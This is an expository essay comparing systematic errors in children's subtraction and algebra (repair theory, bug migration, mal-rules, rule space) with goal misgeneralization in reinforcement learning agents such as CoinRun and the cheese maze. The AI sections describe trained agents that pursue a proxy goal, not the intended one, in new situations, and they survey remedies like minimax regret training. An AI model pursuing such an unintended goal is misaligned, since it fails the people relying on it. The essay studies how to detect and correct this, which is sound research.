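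*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) suggests another way to check whether an agent intends an outcome, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent behaves differently. The original CoinRun agent would behave the same if the coin were guaranteed, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places adapts to where the coin is. The test supports the verdict about the coin, but it doesn't help choose between the three descriptions of where the agent was going.

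### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games. In the first maze game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and enlarged this region in steps. The mice improved, but still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

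In the second maze game, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between matching the target's colour and matching its shape. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line was in the way. Calling this an error would be odd, because nothing in the training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues say it is goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

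"The agent prefers colour to shape" may also be the wrong description. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested agents on a green line and a red line. Both objects are lines, so the agents couldn't choose between them by shape, yet their choices correlated with their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. An agent that seemed to prefer the line's shape had probably learned to detect its target through one of the screen's colour channels, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. The paper suggests that different random starting points in training may lead to different misgeneralized goals.

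In the last game, Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent usually went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the keys it already had, which were shown in the corner of the screen. This case is less clear-cut than CoinRun, because the agent did open some chests and needed keys to earn the reward.

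| Case | What the examples confounded | What separates the rules | What stayed competent | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Borrow-Left | Next column and leftmost column | 365 − 109 | Number facts and the other steps of subtraction | Whether the child has a settled rule or is improvising |
| CoinRun | The coin and the right-hand end | A coin away from the agent's route | Getting past enemies and obstacles | "Go right" or "reach the end" |
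| Maze with cheese | The cheese and the upper right corner | Cheese somewhere else | Finding a way through the maze | A particular place or a general direction |
| Maze with a line | Yellow and the line's shape | A yellow gem and a red line | Finding a way through the maze | Colour in general or one colour channel |
| Keys and Chests | Collecting keys and opening chests | More keys than chests | Collecting keys and opening chests | How much the chests still mattered to the agent's choices |

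In every case the wrong rule works on the training examples, so more examples of the same kind would not correct it. A child could practise a thousand two-column problems without finding out that the column to borrow from need not be the leftmost, just as the CoinRun agent played 100,000 levels without any reason to look for the coin.

The learners resolve the ambiguity in different ways, however. In VanLehn's account, children keep as much detail as they can, so a new problem may leave them stuck. A neural network outputs an action for any screen, so an observer sees no pause when it reaches an unfamiliar case. Langosco and colleagues also expect networks to favour rules that are easier to learn, for instance because they use simpler features or lead to more frequent rewards, which is nearly the opposite of a preference for detail. VanLehn's list of biases would therefore be a poor guide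 to what an agent has learned.

The two cases also differ in how consistently the wrong rule appeared. Only six students in 375 had Always-Borrow-Left, although the textbooks had given all of them the same ambiguous introduction. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several training runs. The later results on colour and shape suggest that this is not always so, and a tester should therefore examine more than one trained agent before deciding what agents learn from a set of training levels.

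*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the point about ambiguity. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but different ones in some other situation. If training can produce any capable agent that does as well as possible in the training situations, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal. How likely this is depends on the learner's biases, which the proof leaves open.

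### How many separating levels are enough?

The success with 2% of levels suggested that a little variety would usually be enough, but the result came from one game, and Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested shares in that range, using three simpler grid games modelled on the earlier ones. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can fall short of the best possible score on the right one. In the cheese maze, these are usually levels with the cheese away from the corner.

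They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. With standard training, where the share stays fixed, agents still pursued the wrong goal at shares below about 10% in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests. In a maze where the cheese normally lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. A share of 2% would therefore have been too small in two of the three games.

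A capable agent can keep pursuing the wrong goal even when some training levels lower its score for doing so. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the levels are distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. Its average score is therefore at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best average, this agent can pass when α is no larger than ε. With α at 1%, ignoring the cheese lowers the average score by at most 0.01.

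As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose looking at the agent's worst levels instead of its average score. They define regret as the gap between the agent's expected score on a level and the best expected score possible on that level. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. If training repeatedly uses the levels with the highest regret, the rare levels that distinguish the two goals come up often. In the ideal case, an agent whose regret is at most ε on every level has an average score within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels, even if the mixture changes after training.

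A teacher who used this method would keep setting the problems on which a child lost the most marks. The teacher would soon get to 365 − 109, if they had some three-column problems to choose from and a correct answer key.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method also needs a source of distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct on them. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods they tried worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas standard training failed. The best one worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that they tested. But it calculated the best possible score by solving each level exactly, which is not feasible in most real tasks. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, it did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. Chests were rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom got a high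 score there by chance, and the method underestimated how much the agent could improve.

If no levels distinguish the two rules, choosing among the existing levels can't help. A version that also edited levels could succeed, but only if its edits could create distinguishing ones. In CoinRun, it would have to be able to move the coin.

### Finding the ambiguity without the reward

Sometimes designers can't give a correct reward in new situations, or don't realise that their examples are ambiguous. Armstrong and colleagues tried to address the first problem. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared the agent's observations with the training levels and produced two possible reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training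 on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without a human choice, the agent tried to satisfy both functions and got the coin in 65.42% of levels.

Both figures are well above the standard agent's 59.13%. Armstrong and colleagues describe the CoinRun problem as solved, which seems too strong for an agent that still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Their algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check why it produced the right two candidates. If it had produced "go right" and "go to the wall", the person would have had no good option.

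In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for the ambiguity. They gave it a description of the cheese maze and samples of the agent's paths. In 80% of their queries, it detected that the cheese and its location always went together. They followed its suggestion to vary the cheese's position, ran the agent in the new mazes, and used GPT-4 to compare pairs of paths. They trained a new reward model on its preferences and used that reward model for the last third of the agent's training.

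This improved the agent's results in seven of ten settings and made no difference in the other three. In one of those three, the cheese was always in the same place. The lack of improvement there makes sense, because the further training took place in the original mazes. If the cheese is always in the corner, even a perfect reward model never rewards the agent for going anywhere else. Recognising that the examples are ambiguous is useful, but the agent still needs experience in which the two rules lead to different results.

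For a small enough task, people can also read the learned rule directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy was a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. In its training grid, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The readable policy helped reveal the misgeneralization, and after retraining on grids with varied positions, the agent solved those as well. Reading the tree is like seeing a child's whole subtraction procedure written out instead of inferring it from the answers. A network that plays from pixels can't be read this way, so Langosco and colleagues had to test theirs with a permeable wall.

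*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether we can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training. It covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests the agents from each in more than 250 new environments. It focuses on multi-stage training because developers now train leading AI systems that way. VanLehn had tried something similar for subtraction, with a model that predicted a child's bugs from the order of their lessons.

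## Errors that change while the gap in knowledge stays the same

Some of the students whom DEBUGGY could not analyse switched from one bug to another in the middle of a test. No single rule predicts such a child's answers, yet all the errors may come from one missing piece of knowledge. Repair theory, which Brown and VanLehn developed to explain where bugs come from, also explains how this can happen. Its main idea, which also underlies VanLehn's account of Always-Borrow-Left, is that a child who reaches an impasse during a test improvises a repair. If the child improvises differently each time, the errors will look erratic.

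### Getting stuck on 63 − 29

Brown and VanLehn wrote out correct subtraction as twelve rules and then deleted rules to see what would happen. A deleted rule stands for something the child has forgotten or never learned, perhaps because the class hasn't reached that lesson. For example, a child who is missing the rule for borrowing tries to take the bottom digit from the top digit in every column, even when the top digit is too small.

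On 63 − 29, this means taking 9 from 3. The child knows this can't be done and so reaches an impasse. Brown and VanLehn describe four repairs for it.

| Repair | What the child does in the units column | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the digits | Works out 9 − 3 = 6 | 46 |
| Write zero | Reasons that taking nine apples from three leaves none | 40 |
| Skip the step | Writes nothing and goes on to the tens | 4 and a blank |
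| Quit | Gives up on the problem | None |

The correct answer to 63 − 29 is 34. A child who reaches the tens column without borrowing from the 6 gets 6 − 2 = 4 there. Ben-Zeev, who writes about errors in mathematical thinking, uses 63 − 29 = 46 as an example of students inventing a method to get unstuck.

Brown and VanLehn limit what can count as a repair, since otherwise they could invent one for every error. A repair has to be a special case of a general way of dealing with difficulty, such as skipping a step, going back to the last choice, or trying the same action in another place. It changes only one action, and the child doesn't look ahead to see where the change will lead. A repair may therefore lead to a second impasse, which needs its own repair. Brown and VanLehn had never seen a bug that required more than three repairs.

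A repair gets the child through the problem but does not supply the missing rule. When another column needs borrowing, the child gets stuck again and may try a different repair.

### Repairs that the child rejects

Children also notice when something looks wrong. Brown and VanLehn call the conditions children check "critics", and suggest that children pick them up by watching a teacher work through examples. One critic forbids a blank in the middle of an answer, and another forbids two digits in one column. If a repair would immediately break one of these conditions, the child rejects it and tries a different repair.

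The critic against blanks should rule out skipping the column, because the theory excludes a repair that breaks a critic on any problem. Skipping would leave a blank at the right-hand end of the answer on 63 − 29, but in the middle on 635 − 291, which breaks the critic. But children do occasionally leave these blanks. VanLehn lists one child who did in a sample of 1,147. Brown and VanLehn kept the critic because without it their theory would also generate a star bug, in which a child who can borrow across zeros reduces the next digit correctly and then leaves the column blank. They suggest that a beginner may not yet have noticed that answers never contain gaps, whereas a child who has reached borrowing across zeros would have. This is plausible, but they did not build it into the theory because it would have let them switch the critic on or off to fit each case.

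A critic can also cause an impasse. Many schools teach children to borrow across a zero by changing it to 10 and later reducing the 10 to 9. A child who leaves out the reduction has no trouble with 504 − 108 until the tens column, where 10 − 0 = 10 has too many digits for one column. If the child writes the 0 and carries the 1, as in addition, the answer is 406. If the child writes both digits anyway, it is 3106. The correct answer is 396.

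### One missing step and five wrong answers

The same theory connects several of the bugs that involve zeros. A child who can borrow from a nonzero digit but has not learned to borrow from zero gets stuck on 305 − 117 when trying to reduce the 0 in the tens column by one. Each repair in the table leads to a known bug.

| Repair when the child cannot reduce the 0 | Answer to 305 − 117 |
|---|---|
| Skip the reduction | 198 |
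| Reduce the 3 instead | 98 |
| Take the difference between 0 and 1, and change the 0 to a 1 | 208 |
| Go back to the units column and swap the digits | 192 |
| Go back to the units column and write zero | 190 |

The first two are Stops-Borrow-At-Zero and Borrow-Across-Zero. The last two use a repair called backup, in which the child returns to the most recent decision and chooses differently. Here the decision was to borrow for the units column, so the child gives up on that borrow and tries 5 − 7 directly. The child can't do this either and needs a second repair. Swapping the digits gives 2 in the units column. The tens column then needs an ordinary borrow from the 3, which the child can do, so the answer is 192.

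VanLehn describes a third-grader, subject 19 of classroom 20, who used two of these repairs on consecutive problems. He got four problems right, including some with simple borrowing, and then met two that required borrowing from zero. On the first, he crossed out the zero but skipped the reduction. On the next, he got stuck at the same point, went back to the units column, and subtracted the smaller digit from the larger. From the two answers alone, we might conclude that he had two unrelated misunderstandings.

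Borrow-From-Zero does not belong in this group, because a child with that bug, who answers 288, never has to do anything impossible and so never gets stuck. Brown and VanLehn therefore predicted that children would switch between Borrow-Across-Zero and Stops-Borrow-At-Zero, but not between Borrow-Across-Zero and Borrow-From-Zero. This prediction makes the theory testable. If children switched freely among all the bugs, we would have no reason to think the switches came from a shared impasse.

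The theory explains much less about how often children choose each repair. In VanLehn's sample of 1,147 students, 64 skipped the step when they could not reduce a zero, but only one left a blank when a column required borrowing. Smaller-From-Larger, the bug that gives 46 for 63 − 29, occurred in 115 students. VanLehn points out that a child can also get this bug without an impasse. A child who has seen that 5 − 2 = 3 may conclude that 2 − 5 is also 3, and will then answer 46 without hesitation. A child who is following a settled rule like this should keep giving answers of the same kind, whereas one who reached 46 by improvising may change to 40.

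### Keeping a repair or choosing again

According to Brown and VanLehn, a child can remember a repair for the rest of the test and then forget it, store it permanently, or choose again when the impasse recurs. The table shows the errors to expect in each case, with slips for comparison.

| What the child does | On one test | On another test two days later |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the repair for the test | One consistent bug | A different consistent bug from the same impasse |
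| Keeps it permanently | One consistent bug | The same bug |
| Chooses again during the test | Several bugs from the same impasse | Several bugs from that impasse, in a different order |
| Makes only slips | Errors on problems of many kinds | Errors on other problems |

A single test can't distinguish a child who keeps a repair for an hour from one who keeps it for years, because both show a consistent bug during the test.

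Researchers call it bug migration when a child switches from one bug to another without any teaching in between. Brown and VanLehn say they first reacted to signs of it with "shock and disbelief". They had assumed that children's bugs would be like bugs in computer programs, which are as stable as the rest of the program.

Unlike noise, the errors of a child who keeps choosing new repairs occur only on problems that lead to the impasse, and each wrong answer matches some repair to it. One student's test shows both patterns. According to VanLehn, student 22 of class 34 missed exactly the six problems that required borrowing from zero.

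| Problem | Correct answer | Her answer | Her repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 − 39 | 63 | 73 | Skip the reduction |
| 9007 − 6880 | 2127 | 2227 | Skip the reduction |
| 702 − 108 | 594 | 504 | Borrow from further left |
| 2006 − 42 | 1964 | 1064 | Borrow from further left |
| 10012 − 214 | 9798 | 808 | Write zero in the tens column, then borrow from further left |
| 8001 − 43 | 7958 | 8068 | Skip the reduction twice |

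Stops-Borrow-At-Zero predicts three of these answers and Borrow-Across-Zero predicts two, so neither is a satisfactory diagnosis. But her errors fell on exactly the six problems, out of 20, that require borrowing from zero. If six errors were placed at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 38,760. That figure overstates the case against carelessness, because slips are also more likely on difficult problems. Still, she got every other problem right, including several with ordinary borrowing, which makes a missing step much more plausible than carelessness.

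### Three repairs on one test

Subject 8 of class 17 had a different gap, the one that leads to the bug Always-Borrow-Left. When the column next to the current one was not the leftmost, this student could borrow from the next column, which is correct, borrow from the leftmost column, or take nothing from any column.

The problem 6591 − 2697 shows how the three repairs differ. In each case the child adds ten to the 1 in the units column and gets 11 − 7 = 4. The tens and hundreds then depend on whether the child has reduced the 9, the 6 or nothing. The results are:

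- 3904 if the child takes nothing;
- 3894 if the child borrows from the next column;
- 2904 if the child borrows from the leftmost column.

The hundreds column also needs a borrow, but the next column is the leftmost one, so the child isn't stuck and all three versions reduce the 6. The student wrote 2904.

VanLehn identifies twelve problems on this test where the student had to choose. The student took nothing on the first three, borrowed correctly on the next two, and borrowed from the leftmost column on the remaining seven. A teacher who saw only the middle of the test, where the student correctly answered 311 − 214 = 97, might have thought the student had worked out how to borrow, but the later errors make this unlikely. Orey's criticism that children learn during a test can explain why a student's answers improve, but it doesn't easily explain why the errors return.

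The three repairs also came in unbroken runs. With the totals fixed at three, two and seven, the twelve choices can be ordered in 7,920 ways, and only six of those keep each repair together. A student who picked afresh each time would produce such an order in about one of every 1,320 tests with those totals. This suggests the student remembered a repair for a while and then dropped it. VanLehn concedes that this kind of memory is hard to verify, because a child who uses the same repair twice may have chosen it twice. The runs in this test are better evidence than a single repetition, though VanLehn presumably picked the test because it was a clear example.

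To make the diagnosis fit, VanLehn also had to allow for slips on four problems and for a second impasse on one problem where the student tried to reduce a zero. The example shows that one child can use three repairs in a single test, but not how common this is.

### Repeating the test two days later

VanLehn reports that children rarely have exactly the same bugs on two tests, even a day apart. Only 4% of the bugs remained stable in one of his studies, and Bunderson found no stable bugs. So when the DEBUGGY program found bugs in 340 of the Southbay students, it showed that each had followed a consistent procedure for one test, but not that they would still be following it later in the week.

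Student 1 of class 34 took the same test on a Monday and again two days later, and was taught no subtraction in between. On both days the student had the Borrow-Across-Zero bug and answered 702 − 108 with 504. But the student was less consistent in columns with a zero on top, sometimes writing 0 and sometimes the bottom digit.

| Problem | Correct answer | Monday | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
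| 702 − 108 | 594 | 504 | 504 |
| 50 − 23 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| 106 − 70 | 36 | 106 | 176 |
| 4015 − 607 | 3408 | 4008 | 4608 |

On Monday, the student wrote 0 in every such column except one. Two days later, they switched freely between the two answers. So the same student can have one error that stays fixed and another that varies, and labeling the whole test "consistent" or "inconsistent" would hide this.

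Some bugs last longer. VanLehn met seventh-graders with bugs that children acquire in third grade, and considered this fairly compelling evidence that children can store a repair for a long time. But a child who learned a wrong rule without getting stuck would also keep it for years, so long-lasting bugs are weaker evidence for repairs than bugs that migrate.

VanLehn writes that repair theory predicted bug migration before anyone observed it in the data, and his *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* (1985) says that a study published in 1982 confirmed this "surprising prediction". But Brown and VanLehn's original paper already mentions anecdotal evidence of migration and says that children had switched between Stops-Borrow-At-Zero and Borrow-Across-Zero, so the prediction does not seem to have come entirely before the evidence. The 1982 study was still a real test, because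 it could have shown that most switches were between unrelated bugs.

### Could the analyst be seeing what the theory predicts?

To tell a changing repair from a slip, a tester needs matched items, which are different problems with the same relevant structure. For example, 305 − 117 and 406 − 128 both require borrowing across a zero for the units column. Suppose a child answers the first with 98, as a child with Borrow-Across-Zero would. The second answer then helps to separate the possible explanations:

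- 188 is what Borrow-Across-Zero predicts, so the child probably has a consistent bug.
- 288 is what Stops-Borrow-At-Zero predicts, so the child may have the same impasse and a new repair.
- 278 is correct, so the 98 may have been a slip.
- 268 fits none of the repairs described here and suggests a slip or some other difficulty.

One pair is not enough, because a right answer doesn't prove that the earlier error was a slip. VanLehn notes that bugs quite often alternate with the correct procedure, as they did for subject 8. With four or five pairs, we could see whether the child keeps failing on this kind of problem and whether the wrong answers keep matching repairs to the same impasse.

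People had to do much of this work by hand because DEBUGGY looked for bugs that lasted a whole test. Brown and VanLehn found their first few examples of changing repairs by closely reading a small part of their data. In the smaller study with matched items, human analysts diagnosed many more students than DEBUGGY did. The analysts may have recognised patterns that the program could not represent, but they may also have seen some that were not there.

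VanLehn knew of this danger, so he used DEBUGGY to determine whether a bug had occurred. That safeguard is missing when the analyst uses the same theory to decide which changes between bugs to accept. VanLehn also warns that slips can look like a migration by chance, and says methods to guard against this had only begun to develop.

We can estimate how much the extra freedom matters by returning to the earlier assumption that a rule has a 1 in 10 chance of matching a random wrong answer. A single bug chosen in advance would match six random errors about once in a million times. If the analyst accepts any of four repairs on each problem, the chance becomes

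(4/10)⁶ ≈ 1 in 240.

If the analyst can also choose among ten possible impasses, the chance of a false match rises to about 1 in 24. In a class of 24 children who each made six random errors, we would expect about one false match. This overstates the risk for a child like student 22, whose errors all fell on the problems that the impasse predicts. To reduce the risk, the analyst should choose the impasse and its repairs before looking at the answers, and should count the problems where the impasse predicts a right answer as well as those where it predicts an error.

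A stricter study could also mix in artificial tests, made by replacing each child's wrong answers with other children's wrong answers to the same problems. If analysts who didn't know which tests were real found migrations equally often in both, the method would be finding migrations that aren't there. VanLehn does say that certain groups of bugs alternate much more often than chance would predict, and Borrow-Across-Zero and Stops-Borrow-At-Zero are among the most common. A pattern that recurs across many children is harder to attribute to an analyst's imagination than one seen in a single test.

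Timing might have provided independent evidence of impasses. Brown and VanLehn suggested that a child who reaches an impasse would pause before the repair, and they had equipment built to record this. VanLehn later reported that he relied on errors instead because children often forget number facts and work them out by counting, so a long pause reveals more about a child's memory for facts than about the procedure.

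### A vague rule instead of an impasse

Derek Sleeman, who studied errors in algebra, proposed a different explanation for some migrations. A child may have learned one rule that is too vague to determine a single answer. For example, a child might believe that when one digit is zero, either digit can be the answer, which would allow both 0 and 7 for 0 − 7. The child would never get stuck, but would follow the same rule in different ways.

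This rule could explain why student 1 of class 34 kept changing answers in columns with a zero on top. VanLehn finds this explanation reasonable and adds that the rule also predicts another observed migration, in which children answer 6 − 0 sometimes with 6 and sometimes with 0. Student 1 showed no sign of this second migration. It could have shown clearly in three columns on the test, the tens of 885 − 205 and the units of 106 − 70 and 9007 − 6880, but the student answered all three correctly on both days. A child choosing at random between the two digits would do that only one time in 64. So if this student had a vague rule, it probably covered only columns with a zero on top.

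Repair theory has trouble explaining the same student's errors, because a column such as 0 − 7 shouldn't cause an impasse for a child who knows how to borrow. Brown and VanLehn tentatively suggest that a child who discovers that you can't borrow *from* a zero may wrongly conclude that you can't borrow *into* one either. The child then gets stuck whenever the top digit is zero, and can write 0 or swap the digits. If this is right, errors in these columns should often accompany bugs like Borrow-Across-Zero, which begin with the same discovery. They do in student 1, and Brown and VanLehn report the same tendency in their limited data on combinations of bugs.

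Sleeman's approach works less well for children who switch among the repairs for borrowing from zero. One vague rule would have to cover skipping the reduction, moving it to another column and abandoning the borrow. VanLehn argues that no natural description covers all three, so we would have to assume that the child already had a strange concept made to fit them. An impasse connects them more simply, since a child might do any of them on finding that a digit can't be reduced.

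In both explanations, something in the child's knowledge is stable while the answers vary, so the errors are neither simply systematic nor simply random. A teacher can therefore be wrong to call such a child careless, or to correct the latest bug as though it were a settled belief. Student 22 needed to learn how to borrow from zero. She would have gained little from a lesson on why she shouldn't skip the reduction, because she did something else on the next two problems.

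### What repair theory leaves unexplained

Repair theory predicts which wrong answers are possible, but it seldom predicts which one will come next. The three ways of keeping a repair describe how children differ, but they don't explain why subject 8 tried three repairs in one test while other children keep one for years. They also make the theory harder to refute, because it can fit a child with one bug, a child with two and a child who changes bugs on every problem. The theory makes stronger predictions about which bugs should not alternate.

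The first version of Brown and VanLehn's theory also generated only 21 of the 89 known bugs. They could roughly double this number by letting the child get stuck under nine extra conditions, such as a 1 at the top of a column. But they left these conditions out of the theory because they had chosen them to fit the data and called them "just as ad hoc as a list of the bugs themselves".

The theory is least satisfactory in explaining how the process begins. Deleting rules describes a gap in a child's knowledge but doesn't explain how it arose, and some deletions produce absurd results. One deletion, for example, produces a child who can borrow across zeros perfectly but subtracts only the units column. Brown and VanLehn could have added a special restriction to prevent such results, but they took them as a sign that deletion was the wrong mechanism and that the theory needed an account of how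 children learn.

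## Algebra and signed numbers: where lists of wrong rules worked less well

A list of bugs works well for written subtraction because schools teach it as a fixed series of steps, and many children make mistakes at the same steps. Algebra gives students more choice about what to do next. One list of wrong rules worked for one group of algebra students but worked badly for another group only a year younger.

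### The Leeds Modelling System

The Leeds Modelling System was a program that diagnosed errors in school algebra using a database of correct rules and wrong ones, which its developer, Sleeman, called "mal-rules". Most of the mal-rules Sleeman found among 15-year-olds were correct rules with one step missing or changed, much like the bugs in subtraction.

| Equation | Correct next line | Wrong next line | What the student leaves out |
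|---|---|---|---|
| x + 5 = 12 | x = 12 − 5 | x = 12 + 5 | Changing the sign of the 5 |
| 4x = 6 | x = 6/4 | x = 6 | Dividing by 4 |
| x = 6/4 | x = 3/2 | x = 3/4 | Dividing the bottom by 2 |
| x = 6/4 | x = 3/2 | x = 6/2 | Dividing the top by 2 |

Leaving out other steps would produce lines such as "x = 6/", which Sleeman never saw. Students apparently knew what an answer should look like, even when they didn't know how to reach it.

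Sleeman reports in *Mis-generalization* that this database could diagnose most of the difficulties of 15-year-olds but left a high percentage of errors undiagnosed among 24 students aged 14. Sleeman then went through the younger students' written work and interviewed them individually.

Two of the students made different errors on 6x = 3x + 12, where the correct answer is x = 4. One wrote 9x = 12 and talked about moving the 3x to the left-hand side, and had probably just forgotten to change its sign. The other wrote 2x = 9 and would only say that it "was all done in one step". Sleeman concluded that the second student had misread 6x as 6 + x. Read that way, the equation is 6 + x = 3 + x + 12, and moving the x on the right to the left without changing its sign gives 2x = 9.

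The first diagnosis is more convincing, because the student described the step that went wrong. The second student's remark also fits other explanations. For example, the student may have counted two x's and then combined the numbers (3 + 12 − 6 = 9). Both methods give the same answer on any equation of this form.

*Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) describes the same difficulty in PIXIE, a later tutoring system. PIXIE combined correct and wrong rules into complete methods and computed each method's answers in advance. The number of methods grows quickly. If two of three steps have one wrong version each, there are four methods, and if the order of two steps also matters, there are eight. Moore and Sleeman wrote a program to find problems on which as many methods as possible would give different answers. As they added wrong rules, such problems became very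 hard to find, and for some pairs of methods none existed.

They therefore made PIXIE compare the intermediate lines a student typed, and ask for more working if several methods still fitted. Young and O'Shea had used similar evidence in subtraction. According to Orey, they found it "crucial" to have the children's worksheets, which showed the borrowing and crossing out.

Sleeman also noticed that students often applied a rule correctly in simple problems but incorrectly in more complicated ones. A bug in the rule should cause errors in both. These errors aren't quite like slips either, because they may recur whenever the problem is complicated enough. Testers should therefore match problems on overall difficulty as well as on the suspected step. Otherwise, a correct answer to an easier problem could make a recurring error look like a slip.

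### Students with more than one rule

Sleeman suggested that students work out rules for themselves from examples and often find several that fit. Suppose a student sees a teacher change 3x = 6 into x = 6/3. The student might correctly conclude that you divide the right-hand number by the left-hand one, or wrongly conclude that you divide the larger by the smaller. The problem 6x = 3 would distinguish these rules, since the first gives 1/2 and the second gives 2.

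So far this resembles the textbook problems that led to Always-Borrow-Left. But in Sleeman's account the student can keep both rules, each with its own strength, and choose between them on every problem. If one rule is much stronger, the student will appear to have a stable bug. If they are about equally strong, the student will keep switching. This would explain bug migration without an impasse. Some of the 14-year-olds knew they had several methods and were unsure which to use.

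Sleeman's study did not show how these students chose which rule to use. This is a serious gap, because a theory that gives each rule an adjustable strength can describe almost any mixture of answers after the fact. To test such a theory, researchers would have to estimate the strengths from a student's early answers and use them to predict how often the student uses each rule later.

*On the Stability of Students' Rules of Operation for Solving Arithmetic Problems* (Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and Arnold, 1989) directly measured how often students switch rules on signed-number problems such as −7 − (−3). In the study, 161 eighth graders took a test of 64 problems, in which the second 32 repeated the first 32 in a different random order. The students wrote their own answers, so the researchers could identify the rules behind them and compare the two halves. Students who had mastered signed numbers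 used the right rules consistently, but inconsistent use of rules was common among the others.

Both halves were part of one test and contained identical problems, so the changes are hard to explain by forgetting over several days or by differences between problems. Practice might explain some of them, if students improved during the test.

### Too short a test or too long a list?

These students may have settled rules that are hidden by slips, with too few problems on a short test to see past them. VanLehn gave roughly this explanation for many of the students whom DEBUGGY could not analyse. But students who have mastered a procedure make slips too, and in the signed-number study they still looked stable. Slips can therefore explain the difference only if the other students made many more of them. They may have, since they presumably found the problems harder, but then a longer test should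 reveal their rules. In many cases, such rules did not reappear in the second set of 32 problems.

A sceptic could make the opposite complaint, that a long enough list will fit anything. Brown and VanLehn partly concede this, calling their catalogue of subtraction bugs "ad hoc (by design!)" because they chose the most powerful descriptive language they could find to record any bug that anyone suspected. As with DEBUGGY, a longer list also makes chance matches more likely, and PIXIE's list could keep growing. After students had used the system, the researchers examined the errors it had failed to diagnose and could add new wrong rules by hand if those errors were consistent.

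However, the Leeds results are evidence against the strongest version of this complaint, that the database could fit any set of answers. It failed to fit the 14-year-olds because it allowed only certain wrong answers, and they often gave others. The subtraction model in Young and O'Shea (1981) also left some errors unexplained. It accounted for about two-thirds of those that did not come from misremembered number facts.

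The risk is greater when researchers add rules to cover errors they have just seen. With a repeated test like the signed-number one, they could guard against this by finding a student's rule in the first 32 answers and then using it to predict the exact answers to the second 32. They can also commit to a classification before they collect or analyse the data. *Finding their way* (Di Lonardo Burr, Xu and Li, 2026) used a pre-registered scheme to classify the fraction errors of 1,055 students at four times in Grades 4 and 5.

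On balance, the evidence that students follow stable wrong rules is weaker in algebra and signed numbers than in subtraction, and even in subtraction few bugs last from one test to the next. Wrong rules describe many individual errors well, but that doesn't show that the student believes the rule or would use it again on the same problem ten minutes later.

### Finding the nearest rule

If students use rules inconsistently, a diagnostic method that requires an exact match will miss many of them. Kikumi Tatsuoka, who led the signed-number study, developed a method called rule space that uses the nearest match instead.

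Suppose one student treats the two minus signs in 7 − (−3) as one and works out 7 − 3, while another thinks that whenever a problem has two or more minus signs, you add the numbers and put a minus in front.

| Problem | Correct answer | Treats two signs as one | Adds and writes a minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 − 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −7 − 3 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 7 − (−3) | 10 | 4 | −10 |
| −7 − (−3) | −4 | −10 | −10 |

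On a test with two problems of each kind, a student who always followed the first rule would get the first four right and the last four wrong. A real student with this rule might slip on one of the first four and get one of the last four right. The student's answers would then differ from the rule's prediction on two of the eight problems.

Rule space plots each student's pattern of right and wrong answers as a point on a graph. One coordinate estimates the student's ability, and the other measures how unusual the pattern is for someone with that score, as when a student misses easy problems but solves hard ones. *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis* (Gierl, Leighton and Hunka) calls these axes theta and zeta. The method also plots the pattern that each known rule would produce, and assigns the student to a nearby rule after allowing for the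 scatter that random slips would cause. The student with two departures from the rule should still be fairly close to that rule's point, whereas a student who also scored four out of eight but made errors of every kind would probably be somewhere else on the graph.

The drawback of this tolerance is that different wrong rules can occupy the same point. The two in the table do, because they miss the same problems, even though their different answers to 7 − (−3) would distinguish them. A student who switched between them on every problem would look perfectly consistent.

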